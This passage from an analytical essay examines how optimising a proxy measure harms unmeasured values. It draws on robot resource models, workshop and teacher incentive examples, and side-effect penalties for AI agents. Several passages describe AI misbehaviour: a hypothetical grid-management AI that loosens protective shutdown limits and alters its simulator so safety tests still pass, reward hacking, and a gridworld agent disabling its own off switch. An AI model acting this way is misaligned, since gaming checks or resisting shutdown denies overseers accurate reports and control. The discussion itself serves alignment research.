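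Theorem 1 assumes nothing about true utility, so it applies even if true utility ignores the measured feature. Neth's example is a *correlated proxy*, where someone cares only about one feature but measures another because the two have tended to go together. If designers care only about beauty and measure happiness for this reason, the robot will still eliminate beauty. The correlation disappears once the robot starts moving resources from beauty to happiness. The part of Theorem 2 that predicts harm doesn't require true utility to increase either, as long as the compactness condition holds.

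The outcome does change if the *proxy* can be satisfied. Suppose the robot's score rises with happiness up to 2 and then stays flat. Getting happiness to 2 takes 4 units of resources and leaves 16, so beauty can be anything from 0 to 4. Reducing beauty would free resources that couldn't improve the score, so the proof of Theorem 1 fails at this step.

But the robot has no reason to protect beauty either. At happiness 2, true utility can be anything from 2 to 6, and all of these states get the same proxy score. Neth suggests that when several states maximise a proxy, one can judge the proxy by the worst of them. Here the worst is (2, 0), with a true utility of 2, so by this standard the satisfiable proxy does worse than the one that always increases with happiness.

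This may be too harsh, since the robot would have to destroy beauty for no benefit. A robot that is efficient in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's sense changes no feature more than it needs to. From (2, 2) it would do nothing, and from (1, 3) it would raise happiness to 2 and leave beauty at 3.

The level at which the proxy is satisfied also matters. A happiness target of 4 leaves room for at most 2 units of beauty, and a target of 4.2 for only 0.7. A target of about 4.25 requires giving up all the beauty, just as if the proxy had no limit. The model also leaves out uncertainty. A robot that could never be sure it had reached its target might keep using resources to become more certain, in which case the proxy would never be satisfied in practice.

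### Harm from missing information

Thomas's post uses a model without a resource budget. The proxy is the sum of true utility and a random error, and someone selects outcomes with a high proxy score. If true utility and the error are independent, strong selection can at worst return expected true utility to its average without selection. One of the post's authors explained in the comments that falling below this average would require some dependence between the two, and said that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell had already modelled that kind of harm.

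The budget creates this dependence. In the picture, the proxy is x and true utility is x + y, so the error (the proxy minus true utility) is −y. The robot increases the error whenever it takes resources from beauty, y.

The author also warned that an unselected outcome isn't always harmless. A very capable AI might put the world in a random state, which would be a catastrophe. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) builds a model around this difference between harmless and catastrophic outcomes. True reward in the model always lies between −1 and 1, so it has the kind of lower bound that Theorem 2 excludes. The agent's goal is *consequentialist*, meaning it scores outcomes regardless of the actions that led to them.

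They compare two kinds of ignorance. In the first, an agent knows nothing about its environment or what people want. A humanoid robot with an untrained neural network, for example, will probably fall over and stay there. They call the best expected result in this case the *contemporary value* and treat it as the value of the world before anyone deploys the AI. In the second, an agent understands its environment very well but pursues a goal unrelated to what people want, so it could rearrange the whole world to suit that goal. They call the best expected result in this case the *primordial value* and take it to be close to zero and far below the contemporary value. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold set between the two values.

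Like Actual Balance, the gap between these values makes the present world much better than what a capable agent with the wrong goal would produce. The model doesn't need features that compete for a budget, so the dispute over resource costs doesn't affect it.

Their main theorem is that a proxy must contain at least D/p bits of information about true reward for a fully capable agent to stay above the threshold. Each outcome has an average chance, across the environments the agent might face, that the agent could bring it about if it tried, and p is the highest of these averages. D measures the distance between two coin-toss distributions, one whose probability of heads is the threshold and one whose probability of heads is the primordial value plus half its standard deviation.

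Roughly, D reflects how hard it is to identify a safe outcome, and dividing by p accounts for most outcomes being out of reach. If the agent can't achieve the first safe outcome the designer describes, it needs another, and so the designer has to describe a long list of them.

Marklund and colleagues argue that the information required would be prohibitive. They imagine an AI that manages an energy grid's software, with a goal based on the number of outages and on simulated safety tests. It might reduce outages by loosening the limits that trigger protective shutdowns, then alter the simulator so that the tests still pass. The designer could fix this fault, but there would be too many others to list in advance. They estimate that describing one outcome might take terabytes, and that the list might need millions or billions of outcomes.

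The theorem doesn't always give such large numbers. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, the primordial value plus half its standard deviation is 0.01, and p is one in a million. Then D is about 2.3 bits, and the minimum is 2.3 million bits, or about 0.3 megabytes. This is only a lower bound, so a safe proxy might need far more. But the theorem gives a prohibitive minimum only if safe outcomes are extraordinarily rare or individual outcomes are extraordinarily hard to bring about. If safe outcomes are common, finding one takes much less information than describing an exact outcome, which may take terabytes.

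The theorem also assumes that the reward of one outcome reveals nothing about the reward of any other. In the picture, by contrast, x + y gives the value of every state, so a designer could repair the proxy by adding one term. To address this limitation, Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of similar outcomes that share a reward. They argue that the required information would still be huge, but they assume that all the outcomes in a group are equally attainable. If a group contained many different outcomes and the agent could nearly always reach one of them, the minimum information required would be much lower.

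They also prove a more hopeful result, called Goldilocks' Law. However little information about true reward the designer can provide, there is some proxy and some limit on optimisation that together give an expected result above the contemporary value. The proof requires only that the best uninformed policies, which look equally good in advance, can turn out differently in practice. The law doesn't guarantee a large gain, and the designer still has to find the right limit.

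## Unmeasured values that help produce the measured ones

According to Theorem 1 in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper, a robot maximising happiness eliminates beauty. The theorem assumes that the cost function C is strictly increasing in every feature. This assumption fails if happiness and beauty are complements, because giving up beauty can then make happiness harder to produce.

### Rest and output

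In a constructed example, a workshop produces output q and its workers get an amount of rest h between 0 and 12. Exhausted workers produce little, and so do workers who rest nearly all the time, so output can be at most 12h − h². True utility is q + 4h, so a unit of rest is worth four units of output. The owner measures only output and maximises it.

| Rest | Highest output | True utility |
|---|---|---|
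| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 27 | 39 |
| 6 | 36 | 60 |
| 8 | 32 | 64 |
| 12 | 0 | 48 |

If rest starts at 3, the owner raises it to 6 because this increases output from 27 to 36. True utility also rises, from 39 to 60, although the owner gives rest no weight. If Theorem 1 applied here, rest would fall to 0 and the workshop would produce nothing.

The theorem's proof fails at the step where lowering the unmeasured feature is supposed to free resources. The workshop's cost function is C = q − 12h + h², where q is output and h is rest. When output is 27 and rest is 3, C is zero. Cutting rest to 2 raises C to 7, so output would have to fall by 7 to bring C back to zero. Raising rest to 4 lowers C to −5, so output could rise by 5.

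Rest and output can therefore rise together from a state where C is zero, which is impossible in the original model. We can't fix this by redefining C, although we could for the person who owns a bed but sleeps on the floor. If C is strictly increasing, a feasible state stays feasible when we lower one of its features, as long as the feature stays above its lower bound. In the workshop, an output of 32 is feasible with 4 units of rest but not with 3, so no strictly increasing C can describe it. The critic who commented on Thomas's post may have had something like this in mind, since a rested person finds most other things easier.

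Theorem 2 fails too. The workshop meets the theorem's compactness condition, but the owner would keep rest at 6 even if it could fall far below zero. The proof also needs C to be strictly increasing.

Rest is protected only as far as it raises output. If rest starts at 8, the owner cuts it to 6, and true utility falls from 64 to 60. How much the workers value rest doesn't affect the owner's choice. If each unit of rest were worth 12 units of output to them instead of 4, the best choice would be 12 units of rest, with a true utility of 144, but the owner would still choose 6, with a true utility of 108.

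Some shortfall is normal even when the features are complements. Near its peak, output barely changes with rest, so increasing rest from 6 to 6.1 reduces output by only 0.01 while adding 0.4 to the value of rest. The owner refuses even this trade. If the peak were instead sharp, and each unit of rest beyond 6 reduced output by 5, which is more than the rest is worth, the owner's choice would also be the best one.

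Studies of real factories provide some evidence of this pattern. In *The Productivity of Working Hours*, Pencavel (2014) examined observations of munition workers, most of them women, and found that output was proportional to hours up to a threshold, then rose at a decreasing rate. In *Recovery from work and the productivity of working hours*, Pencavel (2016) considers the hypothesis that a long week damages workers' later performance by leaving them too little time to recover.

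Government Executive (2014) reports that the workers were in a First World War factory and that their output at 70 hours a week differed little from their output at 56. It quotes Pencavel as saying that six eight-hour days would have produced slightly more output than 70 hours spread over seven days. An owner who cared only about how many shells the factory made would have preferred the shorter week, with its day of rest. But this supports a weekly day off more than short hours in general, because someone maximising output will demand longer hours wherever they still add a little.

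### When a better technique makes things worse

Suppose the workshop gets a machine that needs someone present but not necessarily alert. Output can now reach 50 − h, and the old technique is still available. The machine produces more than the old technique at every level of rest, so the whole frontier moves outward. The best choice is now 12 units of rest and 38 of output, which raises the highest attainable true utility from 64 to 86.

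The owner instead sets rest to 0 and gets an output of 50. True utility falls from 60 to 50, even though all the earlier options are still available. The owner could have kept rest at 6 and raised output from 36 to 44, a Pareto improvement with a true utility of 68. Raising output further, from 44 to 50, required cutting the workers' rest from 6 to 0.

The harm arises because the machine makes the features substitutes. Under the old technique, some rest was necessary for output, but with the machine, every unit of rest reduces output. The cost function is now q + h − 50, which is strictly increasing in both features, so Theorem 1 applies again.

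Other improvements to the same workshop don't have this effect. The next table compares the machine with two other techniques, also constructed for illustration.

| Highest output | Rest the owner chooses | Output | True utility | Best attainable utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12h − h² (the old technique) | 6 | 36 | 60 | 64 |
| 12h − h² + 10 | 6 | 46 | 70 | 74 |
| 16h − h² | 8 | 64 | 96 | 100 |
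| 50 − h (the machine) | 0 | 50 | 50 | 86 |

The second technique adds 10 units of output at every level of rest, so the owner has no reason to change that level. The third makes rest more productive, so the owner provides more of it. All three new techniques expand what is possible, but only the machine leaves the workers and the owner with a lower total than before. To predict how an invention will affect an unmeasured feature, we need to know how it changes that feature's usefulness as well as how far it moves the frontier.

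Livestock farming may have followed a similar course. According to the agricultural economist McInerney (2002), farmers who take animals from the wild, feed and shelter them, treat their diseases and keep predators away improve both the animals' welfare and their productivity. Past some point, however, farmers raise productivity further with methods that make the animals' lives worse. He notes that the average cow gives twice as much milk as in his grandfather's time and that a broiler chicken reaches 2 kilograms in 40 days instead of 70. He attributes this course to demand for more and better food and to competition among producers, not to anyone's plan.

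Even then, production requires some welfare. At the far end of McInerney's curve, the animals are too stressed to survive and production collapses, so a farm that wants to keep producing has to stop before that. In *In what sense does animal welfare have an economic value?* (2016), he still attributes concern about welfare largely to the pursuit of productivity, helped by new technology and production methods. He presents the curve as a conceptual framework and did not derive it from data.

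*Animal welfare and efficient farming* is more optimistic about technology. It lists ways good welfare can increase profits, including lower mortality, less medication and higher prices, and suggests that new genetics, management and technology may resolve the remaining conflicts. It also says these financial benefits "reinforce, rather than replace" the ethical arguments. The workshop illustrates why the ethical arguments are still needed, because the owner's financial reason for allowing rest disappeared when the machine arrived.

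### Paying for one task out of two

Economists studied this problem in employment contracts long before the robot model. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) consider an employer (the *principal*) who pays a worker (the *agent*) to do several tasks. In one of their examples, a teacher teaches both basic skills and higher-order thinking, but tests can measure only the basic skills. A bonus for test scores should lead the teacher to work more on basic skills. Whether the teacher then puts less effort into teaching higher-order thinking depends on how the two tasks interact.

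The teacher puts effort t₁ into basic skills and t₂ into thinking, at a personal cost K(t₁, t₂). (Holmstrom and Milgrom call this cost C, but it is not the cost function above.) The test score is t₁ plus random error, and the teacher's pay is a fixed amount plus a bonus of a for each point.

The teacher works on basic skills until the *marginal cost*, the personal cost of a little more effort, equals the bonus for that effort. Thinking earns no bonus, so the teacher works on it until its marginal cost is zero. That can still be a lot of work, because Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people enjoy working up to a point.

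The interaction is the *cross effect*, K₁₂, the amount by which an extra unit of effort on one task changes the marginal cost of effort on the other. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) defines tasks as substitutes if effort on one raises the marginal cost of the other (K₁₂ is positive) and as complements if it lowers it (K₁₂ is negative). When a bonus leads the teacher to put one more unit of effort into basic skills, effort on thinking, the unpaid task, changes by −K₁₂/K₂₂, where K₂₂ is how fast the marginal cost of teaching thinking rises with effort on it. K₂₂ is always positive, so the bonus reduces effort on thinking if the tasks are substitutes and increases it if they are complements.

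If the teacher does some of both tasks, the best bonus for the employer and the teacher together is

a = (B₁ − B₂K₁₂/K₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(K₁₁ − K₁₂²/K₂₂)).

B₁ is the value to the employer of a little more effort on basic skills, and B₂ is the value of a little more effort on thinking. K₁₁ is how fast the marginal cost of teaching basic skills rises, r is the teacher's aversion to risk, and σ² is the variance of the test's error. The numerator is the full value of one more unit of effort on basic skills, including its effect on thinking. The denominator reduces the bonus because a noisy test makes the teacher's income uncertain, but the reduction is smaller when effort responds strongly to pay.

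In another constructed example, the teacher's cost is ½t₁² + ½t₂² + kt₁t₂ − 3t₁ − 3t₂. The last two terms represent enjoyment of teaching, and k is the cross effect. Each unit of effort on either task is worth 1 to the employer, and rσ² is also 1. The table lists effort on basic skills first and on thinking second.

| Cross effect k | Effort with no bonus | Effort with a bonus of 0.75 | Best bonus |
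|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (substitutes) | 2 and 2 | 3 and 1.5 | 0.29 |
| 0 (independent) | 3 and 3 | 3.75 and 3 | 0.50 |
| −0.5 (complements) | 6 and 6 | 7 and 6.5 | 0.86 |

With substitutes, the bonus of 0.75 raises effort on basic skills by one unit and lowers effort on thinking by half a unit, but with complements it raises both. The best bonus is about three times as large with complements as with substitutes, although the test is equally accurate in both cases.

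If thinking is worth 2 per unit instead of 1 and the tasks are substitutes, the best bonus is zero, even if the test measures basic skills perfectly, because the gain in basic skills is worth no more than the loss in thinking. If thinking is worth 3 per unit, the formula gives a negative bonus, which is a penalty for good scores. Teachers could avoid this penalty by letting scores fall on purpose, so in practice the best bonus may again be zero.

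In the extreme case, apart from pay, the agent cares only about total effort, so the tasks are perfect substitutes. Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of a contractor remodelling a home. The owner can check whether the work is finished on time but can't measure courtesy or attention to detail, and the job is worth nothing without some of these. Any bonus for finishing on time moves all the contractor's effort to speed. With a fixed wage, the contractor is still willing to do some work and doesn't mind how the owner divides it between the tasks. A fixed wage is therefore the best linear contract, even if the contractor is indifferent to risk.

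When offered a bonus, the contractor cuts the unmeasured task to its minimum, which resembles the result of Theorem 1. But the teacher in the numerical case keeps teaching some thinking even when the tasks are substitutes. Unlike the robot, which optimizes only its proxy, the teacher also cares about what the work is like. A later section discusses field studies of incentive pay, which test how well the model predicts what people do.

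The cross effect in the formula measures how much easier or harder one task makes another for the agent, not how it changes the other task's value to the employer. A school may find thinking skills more valuable in pupils who can already read well, but this alone gives the teacher no reason to teach thinking. A bonus can sustain an unmeasured task only if that task makes the work that earns the bonus easier for the agent.

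*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies the multitask model to AI systems. In this version, a system divides limited effort among several qualities of its work, and its evaluators cover only some of them. Wang and Huang prove that the system never puts more effort than is ideal into the qualities the evaluators miss, and usually puts in less. Their basic model assumes that effort on one quality has no effect on the others, so it leaves out complements.

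They discuss complements as an extension. For example, reasoning effort might improve both accuracy and coherence, so an unevaluated quality could "free-ride" on an evaluated one. They argue that this reduces the shortfall but doesn't eliminate it unless the correlation is perfect. The workshop example mostly fits this claim, since rest rises to 6 but not to 8. But the claim needs a qualification, because in the version with a sharp peak the owner chooses the best level of rest without valuing it at all.

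Wang and Huang also conjecture that making a system more capable could leave people worse off, because its work becomes harder to evaluate or because the system puts effort into making it harder to evaluate. The workshop suffers a similar loss even though the owner measures output perfectly before and after the machine arrives, since the new option is enough to cause the loss.

### Whether an optimiser will keep needing what it needs now

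Even so, complements may give little protection against a strong optimiser. The workshop owner values rest only because it helps produce output, and would do without it if another technique produced as much. A stronger optimiser can search more techniques, so it is more likely to find one that does.

The new technique would not have to be much better. Suppose it allows output of up to 37 − h. The owner adopts it because output with no rest is 37, one unit more than the old technique's maximum. True utility falls from 60 to 37, even though the best attainable utility rises from 64 to 73, because the new technique also allows 12 units of rest with 25 of output. If it allowed only 35 − h, the owner would ignore it and keep rest at 6. Rest is therefore protected only if the old technique has the higher maximum output, and a small difference in output can remove that protection.

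The correlated proxies that Neth discusses may seem to support this objection. Anyone who watched the workshop while rest rose from 3 to 6 would have seen output and well-being rise together and might have concluded that output was a safe measure. But Neth's explanation of why such correlations disappear relies on Theorem 1, which assumes from the beginning that the features are substitutes. The explanation therefore cannot show that complements will turn into substitutes.

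A wider search can also favour the unmeasured feature. If the owner finds both the machine and the technique that allows 16h − h², the owner will choose the technique, because it produces 64 and the machine produces 50, and rest will rise to 8. An optimiser has a reason to look for ways to do without rest, because rest takes time from work, but it has as good a reason to look for ways to get more out of rested workers. Which search succeeds depends on the techniques that exist, so the objection is a prediction about technology and not a consequence of maximising a proxy.

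The prediction is more plausible for some features than for others. Farm animals have to be alive to produce milk under any husbandry method, but they may not need to be comfortable. An optimiser that needs a feature is likely to protect a minimum of it more reliably than the level people would choose. A feature's usefulness can also change over time. If a better technique later makes rest useful again, the owner will restore it, but an optimiser that has destroyed something irreplaceable can't bring it back once it becomes useful.

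## Revising or limiting the target

Theorem 1 applies to a robot that maximises one fixed proxy without limit. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider what happens if the robot must leave the unmeasured features unchanged, if the human can replace the proxy over time, or both. These results keep the compactness condition and also assume that true utility is concave and the cost function C is convex. Roughly, each further unit of a feature adds no more to true utility than the one before and takes at least as many resources.

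### Holding the unmeasured features constant

The simplest remedy is to forbid the robot to change any unmeasured feature. The human defines the proxy as true utility with the unmeasured features fixed at their starting levels. By Proposition 2, the proxy then equals true utility in every state the robot may enter, so the robot can't raise one without raising the other. One of the paper's reviewers called this result more a definition than a theorem, but the rule does prevent the harm. In the example with happiness and beauty, a robot that starts at (3, 3) and can't change beauty stops at (3.58, 3), where true utility is 6.58. Without the rule, true utility ends at 4.25.

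How much the robot can gain depends on where it starts. At (4, 2) there is no slack, so a robot that may change only happiness can't gain anything. A robot with two measured features can still trade one for the other, but this doesn't always help. At (7, 7, 1, 1) in the recommender example, revenue and engagement quality are already in their best proportion, so true utility stays at 16 although 20 is possible.

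The rule can also be too strict, because it forbids increases as well as decreases. In the workshop, it would stop the owner from raising rest from 3 to 6, so true utility would stay at 39 instead of rising to 60. A rule that only forbade lowering rest would allow this improvement. It would also keep rest at 8, the best level, if rest started there.

### The growing tree

A reviewer of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper objected that keeping things constant is often undesirable in a world that changes by itself. If a tree is growing and its height isn't in the proxy, the robot has to keep cutting it to hold its height constant. The reviewer concluded that the remedy works only where the robot is the sole source of change. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's reply didn't change this assessment.

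One answer is to compare the world with what it would have been without the robot, rather than with how it started. The tree would have grown anyway, so the robot should let it grow. Proposition 2 would then guarantee that people end up better off than they would have been without the robot, which may still be worse than where they began.

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) tested several such comparisons in gridworlds, small simulated environments made of squares. The agent received a reward for its task and a penalty for deviating from a *baseline*, the state chosen for comparison. The penalty covered the state of the whole environment, so nobody had to list the features to protect.

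In one gridworld, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry person while the agent walks to a goal. When the baseline was the starting state, two of the three penalties tested led the agent to take the sushi off the belt, because eating it is irreversible. When the baseline was the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing from the start, the agent left the sushi alone.

The second baseline caused a different problem in a gridworld that rewarded the agent for rescuing a vase from the belt. The vase would have broken without the agent, so a rescued vase counts as a deviation from the baseline. Under several versions of the penalty, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break. *Low impact agency* (2023) describes the same baseline as requiring an agent that has already had a large impact to undo it as far as possible, whatever harm that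 causes.

Krakovna and colleagues avoided both problems with a *stepwise* baseline, which is what would have happened if the agent had done nothing at its latest step only. To catch delayed effects, they projected both the actual state and the baseline forward. This answers the tree objection in principle, but they computed the baselines with a perfect model of a tiny environment. It also isn't always clear what "doing nothing" means. In their example, an agent is driving on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. The agent would get no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway.

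### The worst case and the efficient robot

The other remedy lets the robot affect the unmeasured features, but at fixed intervals the human reviews what has happened so far and keeps the proxy, replaces it or switches the robot off.

This does not help against the worst-case robot described earlier, which could destroy a large amount of an unmeasured feature for a tiny gain before the human next intervenes. By Proposition 3, the largest gain the human can guarantee is therefore zero, achieved by switching the robot off at once.

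Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call this result unsatisfying and then assume that the robot is efficient, meaning that it changes no feature more than its result on the proxy requires. The paper's supplement, *Avoiding the Midas Touch* (2020), describes such a robot as one that doesn't purposelessly lower unmeasured features.

An efficient robot therefore lowers no unmeasured feature while resources remain unused. Suppose it were about to enter a state with unused resources and less beauty than at the start. Because C is continuous, the robot could keep slightly more beauty and stay within the budget. Happiness, and so the proxy, would be the same, and beauty would be closer to its starting level, so the definition excludes the lower-beauty state. The same holds for measured features, since raising one back towards its starting level would improve the proxy.

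Before it does any damage, an efficient robot thus takes the kind of gain that the critic in the comments had in mind. Efficiency is a stronger assumption than the word suggests, because a robot that cares only about happiness has no reason of its own to use idle resources before it takes resources from beauty. To be efficient in this sense, it has to track how much it changes features that its proxy leaves out. If the human never changes the proxy, even an efficient robot goes from (2, 2) to (4.25, 0).

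### Choosing features by sensitivity

Once the slack is gone, the human has to decide which features the robot should promote at the expense of others. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell base the choice on *sensitivity*, the gain in true utility per unit of cost from raising a feature slightly. For feature i it is

(∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ),

where U is true utility and sᵢ is the level of the feature. In the recommender example, every feature adds 1 to true utility per unit, and raising a feature from level s adds 2s to the sum of squares per unit. The sensitivity is therefore 1/(2s), which is high for features that are scarce.

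In Theorem 3, the human can put J features in the proxy and chooses the J with the highest sensitivities. The proxy gives these features the same value they have in true utility when the other features are fixed at their current levels. Near the current state, any efficient move that raises the proxy then also raises true utility, because any resources the robot takes from an unmeasured feature go to a measured one, where they increase true utility more.

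At (1, 1, 5, 5), revenue and engagement each have a sensitivity of 0.5, and diversity and well-being each have 0.1, so the designers are right to choose revenue and engagement at the start. At (7, 7, 1, 1), the sensitivities of revenue and engagement have fallen to about 0.07 and those of diversity and well-being have risen to 0.5, so the human should now ask for diversity and well-being instead. Raising each of these from 1 to 1.5 takes 2.5 units of the budget, which the robot can free by lowering revenue from 7 to about 6.82. True utility rises from 16 to about 16.82.

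The guarantee holds only near the current state. A robot that keeps maximising diversity and well-being ends at (0, 0, 7.07, 7.07), which is worth 14.14, no more than the state it reaches with the original proxy. Proposition 4 adds a speed limit so that the robot can't leave the safe neighbourhood before the human next intervenes. If it could get from (7, 7, 1, 1) to (1, 1, 7, 7) between two interventions, the human would see a total of 16 each time and might swap the proxies back and forth for ever, while the robot passed through better states. The frequency of updates therefore matters even if the robot's moves are reversible, as a contributor to the Alignment Newsletter noted.

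Hadfield-Menell suggests in a podcast interview, Imbue's *Dylan Hadfield-Menell, UC Berkeley/MIT* (2021), that a proxy need not define what people want in the long run if it gives local directions of improvement.

Following these directions doesn't always lead to the best state. Theorem 3 needs a clear gap between the features in the proxy and the rest, and there may be none. Suppose revenue is 8 and the other three features are each about 3.46, giving a true utility of 18.39. If the proxy has room for two features, the human has to leave out one of the three tied features. The robot may then take resources from that feature instead of revenue. It could move to (8, 4, 4, 2), where true utility is 18.

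### Trading two features at a time

Proposition 5 avoids this problem by combining both remedies. At each step, the proxy contains the most and least sensitive features, with ties broken arbitrarily, and the robot must keep all the others constant. Suppose the features are again revenue, engagement quality, diversity and well-being, in that order. Starting from (7, 7, 1, 1), the human could first have the robot trade revenue for diversity and then engagement quality for well-being.

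| State | Sensitivities | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| (7, 7, 1, 1) | 0.07, 0.07, 0.5, 0.5 | 16 |
| (5, 7, 5, 1) | 0.1, 0.07, 0.1, 0.5 | 18 |
| (5, 5, 5, 5) | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 20 |

In the first step, the robot maximises revenue plus diversity. Their squares add up to 50 throughout, so revenue plus diversity is highest when both are 5, and the robot stops there. Because the other two features are fixed, every gain in this proxy is an equal gain in true utility.

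All three states are on the frontier, and each step lowers one feature by 2 and raises another by 4. Neither step is a Pareto improvement, but both raise the total. The procedure therefore doesn't depend on slack or complements. It improves the world by making sacrifices, but unlike the original robot, it makes only sacrifices that are worth making.

This provably leads to the best state. True utility never falls and can't rise forever, so it approaches a limit. At that limit, all the resources are in use and all the sensitivities are equal, since otherwise another trade would raise true utility. Because U is concave and C is convex, no other feasible state can be better.

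The second part can fail if features become easier to produce in larger amounts. Suppose two features, x and y, must satisfy √x + √y ≤ 4, and true utility is x + y. At (4, 4), the sensitivities are equal and true utility is 8. A human who relied on sensitivities would see nothing to improve, even though (16, 0) is also feasible and gives a true utility of 16.

### What the human has to know

The reviewer who described the tree also objected that one can't compute sensitivities without knowing true utility. A human who knew true utility could just give it to the robot. Neth makes a similar point about measurement. Different features enter the proxy at different times, so the human has to be able to measure all of them, and it isn't clear why anyone who could do that would use a proxy.

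This objection is stronger in the recommender example, where the designers left well-being out because it is extremely hard to measure. At (7, 7, 1, 1), well-being is one of the two most sensitive features, so the remedy requires them to include it. This is likely to happen often, because an optimiser runs down unmeasured features, and with diminishing returns those features become the most sensitive.

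A partial reply is that rough knowledge can still bring the human some benefit. In the first step of the example, suppose the designers wrongly count a unit of diversity as worth three units of revenue. The robot then moves to about (2.24, 7, 6.71, 1), where true utility is 16.94, less than the 18 they could have had but more than the 16 they started with. They can be wrong by a factor of up to seven in either direction without lowering true utility. They can therefore improve on a bad state without the accurate values they would need to reach the best one. They still have to measure diversity and keep the other two features constant.

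Errors about relative value do more damage when nothing is held constant. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study proxies that count every feature but trade them off at the wrong rates. They prove that, if the feasible set is bounded, some such proxy leads to a true utility at or below a given level if and only if some state on the frontier has a true utility that low. In one example, a restaurant's AI system values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, but gives up satisfaction completely to serve more meals.

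In the recommender example, a proxy that gives revenue 100 times the weight of each other feature ends with revenue near 10 and the other three features near 0.1. True utility is then about 10.3, lower than the 14.14 reached by a proxy that omits diversity and well-being. Including every feature is therefore not enough. But a proxy that gives revenue and engagement twice the weight of the others ends with a true utility of about 19, so moderate errors in the weights can be fairly harmless. Cross and colleagues acknowledge that they show only that catastrophic proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce them.

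Neth also objects that the remedies assume compactness, which excludes any true utility function with a lower bound. This objection seems less serious. In Proposition 5, compactness ensures that a best state exists to converge to, but a limited budget and lower bounds on the features can ensure that too.

### Chill optimization

Neth proposes a less demanding strategy called *chill optimization*, in which people construct the best proxy they can and start maximising it. They can tell whether things are getting better or worse overall without measuring true utility or any sensitivities. If things get worse, they stop, look for a better proxy and try again.

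In the picture, people who start an efficient robot at (2, 2) can stop it when the slack runs out and true utility begins to fall. This leaves them with a true utility of 6, much more than the 4.25 they would get by letting the robot finish. To reach the best state, they would need a proxy that includes beauty.

Neth points out that the strategy doesn't guarantee an improvement, because true utility may fall from the beginning. It can also make people stop too early. If a robot that starts at (2, 2) eliminates beauty before it raises happiness, anyone who stops it while utility is falling ends up with less than the original utility of 4, although letting it finish would have brought a small gain.

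A greater difficulty is that people may not notice true utility falling if it depends on things that nobody can measure. The effects may also appear late. From (4, 2), the next 0.1 of happiness lowers true utility by 0.39, and the 0.1 after that lowers it by more than 0.7, so the harm grows faster the longer the delay lasts.

Even people who see a change may not know what caused it. Neth mentions hostile agents and natural disasters, which could make things worse while the proxy is doing good. Improvements from elsewhere can just as easily hide the damage a proxy is doing.

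The strategy also requires that it be possible to stop pursuing the target. Neth thinks the strategy is plausible for public policy but notes that there may be legal or institutional reasons to keep pursuing a failing target. An AI system might resist being switched off, though Neth considers this problem easier to solve than finding the best proxy for every state. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell likewise require that the robot not hinder the human's ability to change the proxy.

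This requirement can conflict with other safeguards. A rule that forbids only decreases would have been better for the workers' rest, but it can leave an agent free to prevent its own shutdown. In one of the gridworlds that Krakovna and colleagues used, the agent could disable its own off switch. When the baseline was a world where the agent had done nothing, penalizing every kind of change stopped the agent from disabling the switch, but penalizing only decreases did not.

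Another option is to limit the optimisation from the outset, so that less depends on noticing the harm in time. Cross and colleagues recommend research into designs such as *quantilizers*, which choose at random from the best-scoring fraction of the available actions instead of always taking the best one. If a robot in the picture chose among states this way, with every feasible state equally likely at first, the average true utility would be about 3.8 across all feasible states, about 5.0 across the happiest tenth and about 4.7 across the happiest hundredth. The single happiest state has a true utility of 4.25. Some selection for happiness therefore raises average true utility, but stronger selection undoes part of the gain. Even the happiest tenth averages less than the 6 that people have at (3, 3), so from there they would do better to leave the robot off.

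## Efficiency gains and how common they are

An efficient robot uses up the gains that require no sacrifice before it reduces any of the features its proxy omits, so how long it stays harmless depends on how far the world is from the Pareto frontier. Economists have argued about that distance since the 1960s, first using reports on individual factories and later using randomised experiments.

### Removing waste and inventing techniques

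People can become more efficient by removing waste, which takes them towards the frontier, or by inventing a better technique, which moves the frontier outward. The gains from removing waste eventually run out, but nobody can say in advance where the gains from invention end.

Real cases are harder to classify. Harvey Leibenstein's *Allocative Efficiency vs. "X-Efficiency"* (1966) cites the electric locomotives in American copper mines, which cut costs by 67%. Some mines began using them in the mid-1920s, but by 1940 less than a third of the mines' locomotives were electric. A mine with old locomotives was well inside the frontier if the feasible set includes everything that anyone knew how to do. But the owner may not have known about the saving or had the money for an electric one, so the mine may have been on the frontier if the feasible set includes only what that owner could have done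 at the time.

Knowledge also comes in degrees. Leibenstein points out that a manager may only vaguely sense that a better method exists, and will look into it only with a strong enough reason. When the manager adopts the method, it is hard to tell whether the firm has learned something new or has started using what it already knew.

### Leibenstein's case for widespread waste

Most economists of the time studied *allocative efficiency*, or whether resources go to the uses people value most. Monopolies and tariffs reduce it by distorting prices, but the estimated losses were tiny. One study estimated the loss from monopoly in the United States in 1929 at 0.07% of national product. None of the losses Leibenstein lists is above 1%, except for a deliberately extreme estimate for Chile.

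He uses simple arithmetic to explain why they are so small. Suppose that half of a country's output comes from monopolies that charge 20% more than competitive firms would, and that buyers respond by purchasing 30% less. The loss comes only from the purchases that people no longer make. Some of these were worth almost the full 20% extra to the buyer and others almost nothing extra, so the average loss is about 10%. A 10% loss on 30% of purchases is 3% of these industries' output, or 1.5% of the country's.

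Waste inside a firm is different because it affects everything the firm makes. If a fifth of the same industries' costs were waste, the loss would be roughly 10% of the country's output.

Leibenstein used the term *X-efficiency* for how close firms come to getting the most out of their inputs. Much of his evidence came from advisers whom the International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency, sent to factories in poorer countries and in Israel. The advisers rearranged workshops, improved the handling of materials, reduced waste or changed how people worked and were paid. As far as Leibenstein could tell, none of this took additional capital. The table gives a few of the results.

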